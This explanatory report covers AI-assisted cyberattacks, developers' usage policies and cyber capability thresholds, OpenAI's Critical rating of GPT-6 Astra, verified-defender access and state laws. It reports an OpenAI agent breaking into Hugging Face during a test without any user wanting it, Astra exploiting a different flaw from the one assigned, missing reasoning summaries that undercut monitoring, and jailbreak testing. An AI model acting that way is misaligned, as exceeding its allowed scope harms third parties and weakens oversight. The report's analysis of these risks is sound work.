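None of the main intrusions depended on a model's ability to read images or produce sound. Google found one attacker who asked a model for photos of a target using a computer, to identify the computer's make. It also found what sounded like cloned voices of real journalists in a pro-Russian influence campaign, but such campaigns belong in a different risk category. Fraud using images and audio may be more common than these reports suggest, since victims and banks would notice it before a security firm did.

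The record also includes attacks that AI systems carried out without a person directing them. Otto mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The intrusion was real, but nobody has shown that a user wanted it, so it shouldn't be counted as misuse.

### Do "faster development" and "a threshold crossed" conflict?

SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* draws a reassuring conclusion from the Unit 42 study, while Google's November report describes agents that have crossed a significant threshold. The two mostly cover different things at different times, so they conflict less than they seem to.

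Unit 42 counted files in records that end in June 2025, while Google examined whole operations, and its main case dates from late 2026. An agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses tools already on the victim's system may leave no new malware to count. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins in Anthropic's report began with stolen credentials. If every attack worked that way, a study of malware samples would find nothing, even if break-ins increased sharply.

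Neither half of SecurityWeek's headline is well established, though. Unit 42 didn't compare the success of AI malware with that of other malware. Its main evidence for faster development is that FunkSec's author produced seven versions in six days. Many programmers could do that without AI by making small changes and rebuilding the program.

Google's claim is better supported if the threshold is that a system can go from a newly published fix to a break-in with nobody watching. There is much less evidence that such attacks are common or especially damaging, since Google has published one main example and Otto's account gives no number of victims. The attacks also left plenty of traces for investigators. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in the company's statement that the attacks relied on unfixed problems rather than groundbreaking methods.

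On 12 November 2026, Unit 42 published research on attackers using autonomous AI against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations. In August it had found no sign of targeting in its data and inferred that criminals were attacking opportunistically. A change in attackers' behaviour after June 2025 would explain the difference, and this is another reason not to treat the 3% as a current figure.

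Opinions differ on what defenders should do. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's director of threat intelligence, said in an interview published by Unit 42 that AI-assisted attacks don't yet require organisations to redesign their defences. Hultquist thinks defenders will have to adopt their own AI agents or risk falling behind. Each view suits what the speaker's employer sells, but that doesn't show which is right.

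Midnight Blizzard's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and kept changing it until the products no longer did. This weakens defences that look for a known file, but it does less to hide what a program does, which is what some of Unit 42's methods examined. Piazza's advice is therefore more convincing for organisations that already use such methods and install updates within hours than for those that take weeks.

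Hultquist told ITPro that we can assume all attackers now use AI in some way. If he is right, the share of attacks that "involve AI" will soon be almost useless as a measure, much like the share that involve a search engine. The time from an attacker's first access to the theft of data would be more useful. Anthropic describes one intruder who went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Incident responders could compare such times across hundreds of break-ins from before and after attackers started using agents.

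## Where do developers and regulators set limits?

Developers' usage rules ban conduct, such as writing malware, however small the harm. The attackers whom Anthropic caught in 2026 were breaking its rules from their first harmful request, but a rule does little until someone notices the breach. Developers therefore also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection, even if nobody has misused the model yet. For example, a model that can break into well-defended systems may cross a threshold before it has any customers.

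### What usage policies ban

OpenAI has the shortest rules on this subject. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious cyber activity. They also ban fraud, scams and impersonation, but don't name malware or phishing.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more detailed. Its section on compromising computers lists eight kinds of conduct, from ransomware to bypassing authentication systems without authorisation. Anthropic added the section in September 2025 because agents' growing abilities had created new risks of large-scale abuse, according to its *Usage Policy Update* (2025).

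Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* dates from December 2024, before most recorded attacks by AI agents. Google explained in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the new text explicitly banned phishing and malware but added no new restrictions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Covered by the ban on malicious cyber activity | Named, with ransomware as an example | Named |
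| Phishing | Covered by the ban on fraud and impersonation | Named under fraud, with lookalike websites | Named under security |
| Unauthorised access | Bans breaching another's system | Bans it in detail | Bans abuse of infrastructure and services |
| Security work | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | Exception for authorised work | Exceptions in certain cases |

All three policies would rule out the copied bank login page. They differ more in how they treat security professionals. Anthropic explicitly allows testing with the system owner's permission or within a company's published scheme for reporting flaws. OpenAI has no such general exception, though a penetration tester may not need one, since a test the owner ordered is hardly malicious. Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* notes that Google also permits exceptions.

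Anthropic's exception applies only to the section on compromising computers. Phishing, social engineering and malware also appear in a section on fraud, which has no such exception. Read literally, the policy lets a university use Claude to attack its own login system but not to send its staff a practice phishing email, as the university in Braunschweig did with other models. Anthropic may not enforce the rule that way, but a careful security team would ask first.

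Developers enforce these rules mostly by monitoring how people use their products. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated systems and human review. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access or close their accounts. It also states that a blocked request doesn't prove the user broke a rule. This is reasonable, since its filters deliberately block some harmless requests.

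### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds, called High and Critical. A model is High if it could automate cyber operations from end to end, or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws, according to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

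- it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal

OpenAI can't release a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model rated Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. This is sensible, because such a model could do damage without being released if it were stolen or acted on its own.

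OpenAI's models crossed both thresholds within a year. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's best score in capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. It also reports that the company would plan for every new model to reach High. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and the first Critical one, GPT-6 Astra, in September. By then, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag test because it had become too easy.

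Anthropic, by contrast, has published no cyber threshold against which outsiders can check its decisions to restrict its strongest cyber models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises the tests under that policy, which cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Anthropic reports cyber tests under a separate heading, and the summary gives no level of hacking ability that would trigger stronger protection. The November card for version 5.2 also reports cyber tests separately, judging by the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

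The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by potential harm. A model reaches the threshold if it could help attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what the public cares about than a list of technical feats, but it is harder to test because the harm depends on who has the model, what they could already do and how quickly defenders respond. OpenAI's conditions are easier to check in a laboratory, though words such as "many" and "hardened" leave plenty of room for judgement.

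OpenAI's framework has drawn similar criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The commentary expresses particular concern about the cyber thresholds. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework, which it wrote before it had a model like Astra.

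### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and two days later the company released the model to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it within days, but without its strongest cyber functions.

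OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI rated High. OpenAI ran the first two tests and the security company Irregular ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (262 tasks, best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
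| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used inside OpenAI (22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack tasks (10 challenges, solved at least once) | 6 | 9 |

The improvement is large and appears in every test, including Irregular's, so one company's scoring can't explain it. The scores are less useful for deciding whether Astra met the Critical definition. SRE-Bench tests a skill that malware analysts need as much as attackers do, and its 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. Solving a long attack task once is also easier than solving it reliably, and Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, against 27% for Sol.

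Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI distrusts that result because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol and also found and used two zero-days, which memorization can't explain.

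OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from two tests on widely used software. Security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Within 12 hours, it had found new flaws in an operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. In the browser test, Astra's first successful attack came after 29 hours, on a copy that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release.

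Irregular's findings are more mixed. Astra found severe zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a person without a login read and change data. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its published examples are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI and Irregular may have given Astra different amounts of time and computing power; OpenAI let it run up to 64 helper agents at once.

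The Critical rating therefore seems partly precautionary, which is reasonable because a test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A better set of tools might have let the model do more. The rating also delayed some of OpenAI's work and raised its costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, and monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

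None of these tests included a security team trying to stop the attack. Some of the published results also came from the version of Astra that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Running such tests has itself become risky. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. OpenAI now uses a version of the test that stays offline.

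Government bodies also test developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. Its published work on Astra concerned monitoring. The institute found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated attacks. If customers' summaries were missing at a similar rate, anyone relying on them to spot misuse would have little information.

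### Why a Critical model could still be released

OpenAI uses thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, so Astra could be released even though it reached Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviewed Astra's safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI planned for three disasters: malicious code that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions. It also considered people who split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several conversations or accounts. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model refuse most dual-use requests and monitors more of the user's activity, which partly addresses split attacks.

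In a test with 400 or so disguised requests, Astra would be expected to resist roughly nine in ten.

OpenAI measured a rate of 91.5% for Astra, against 59% for Sol. The number of requests is an estimate from the published margins of error. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the requests to defeat earlier models. However, half of the requests came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so the gain isn't just memorisation. The figures also exclude the filters that OpenAI adds to its products. Four outside companies tested the model with those filters and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some new ones, which it then addressed.

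### Does a capable model make people better attackers?

Most cyber tests measure what a model does alone, but many misuse cases involve a person working with a model. For CYBERSECEVAL 3 in 2024, Meta tested how much a model helps people hack. It recruited 62 employees, about half of them experts in attacking systems and half novices. They attempted one practice hacking exercise without a model and then another with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22% more stages with the model, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Meta concluded that the model gave no clear advantage.

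Even the novices' gain is hard to interpret, because they had already practised for an hour when they began the second exercise. A better trial would assign people to the two conditions at random. The result is also two years old and comes from Llama 3, which was far weaker than Astra, so it offers no reassurance about current models.

The cyber tests that OpenAI lists for Astra include no trial with people, though for biology the company refers to earlier studies of how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The omission matters more for ordinary crime than for the Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human help. A model that solves 38% of FrontierCyber's challenges might turn a novice into a competent intruder or mostly save time for people who were already competent, and the score is consistent with both.

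### Wider access for verified defenders

Developers can't tell from a request alone whether it came from a penetration tester or a thief, so they have started checking who the user is and loosening safeguards for people they trust. Anthropic offers its Mythos models this way, and security workers can apply through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its wider Daybreak programme. In May 2026, its most permissive level was a preview for specialised work such as penetration testing, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*.

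The user's access level greatly affects how many security tasks Astra completes. On OpenAI's test tasks that required a small working attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with an access level called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate a full attack for a client, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

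The case for verified access is strong. Defenders have to prove that a flaw is real before a busy software company will fix it, and many face high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Verification also gives the developer an identified user to investigate if something goes wrong.

However, proving who you are doesn't prove that you have permission to attack a particular system. Trusted accounts are also worth stealing, because the thief gets their looser safeguards. OpenAI therefore requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security, and it keeps monitoring them. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026), apparently a copy of a news article, mentions that a few unauthorised parties have already gained access to Anthropic's first Mythos model.

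Another objection is that private companies decide who counts as a defender. A bank's security team can easily produce the paperwork, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder, especially in a country the developer considers high-risk, even though the bank may run that volunteer's code. OpenAI lets individuals apply as well as organisations, which helps. On balance, verified access is better than giving everyone the same answer, provided that volunteers like this can get it.

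### Models that anyone can download

All these arrangements depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't read their requests, close their accounts or check their identities. The model may still refuse some requests, but a skilled user can train that behaviour out of it. A licence may forbid misuse, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach.

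Limits on hosted models therefore delay misuse, and the delay is longer when open-weight models lag further behind. In the meantime, defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools. This helps less if organisations are slow to install the fixes.

Competition could weaken the limits on hosted models too. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can argue that its restraint achieves little once a rival has released a model with the same abilities. But if every company reserves the right to adjust its requirements this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is a good argument for public rules.

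### What public rules require

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. This risk covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making such attacks easier for people with less skill. Signatories define their own levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

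California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

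That definition leaves out most of the misuse on record. People directed every step of several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's report, so those breaches would not meet the first condition, however much data the attackers took. The automated attack that Google described in November might meet it, but nothing published suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The European definition fits this risk category better because it includes a model's help to a human attacker.

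New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and resemble California's law. New York shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits may be the most useful addition, since outsiders otherwise depend on the developer's own account of whether it followed its framework.

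California's law doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which a developer must hold a model back, and the European code lets the developer set it. A company with a vague framework may therefore find it easier to comply than one with precise thresholds. These rules can apply to the developer of an open-weight model, but they don't stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model from using it.

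The US government has also intervened more directly, with export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of launching them in June 2026. A jailbreak had prompted the controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who kept trying might still get through, so Anthropic would also have to notice the failed attempts and close the account.
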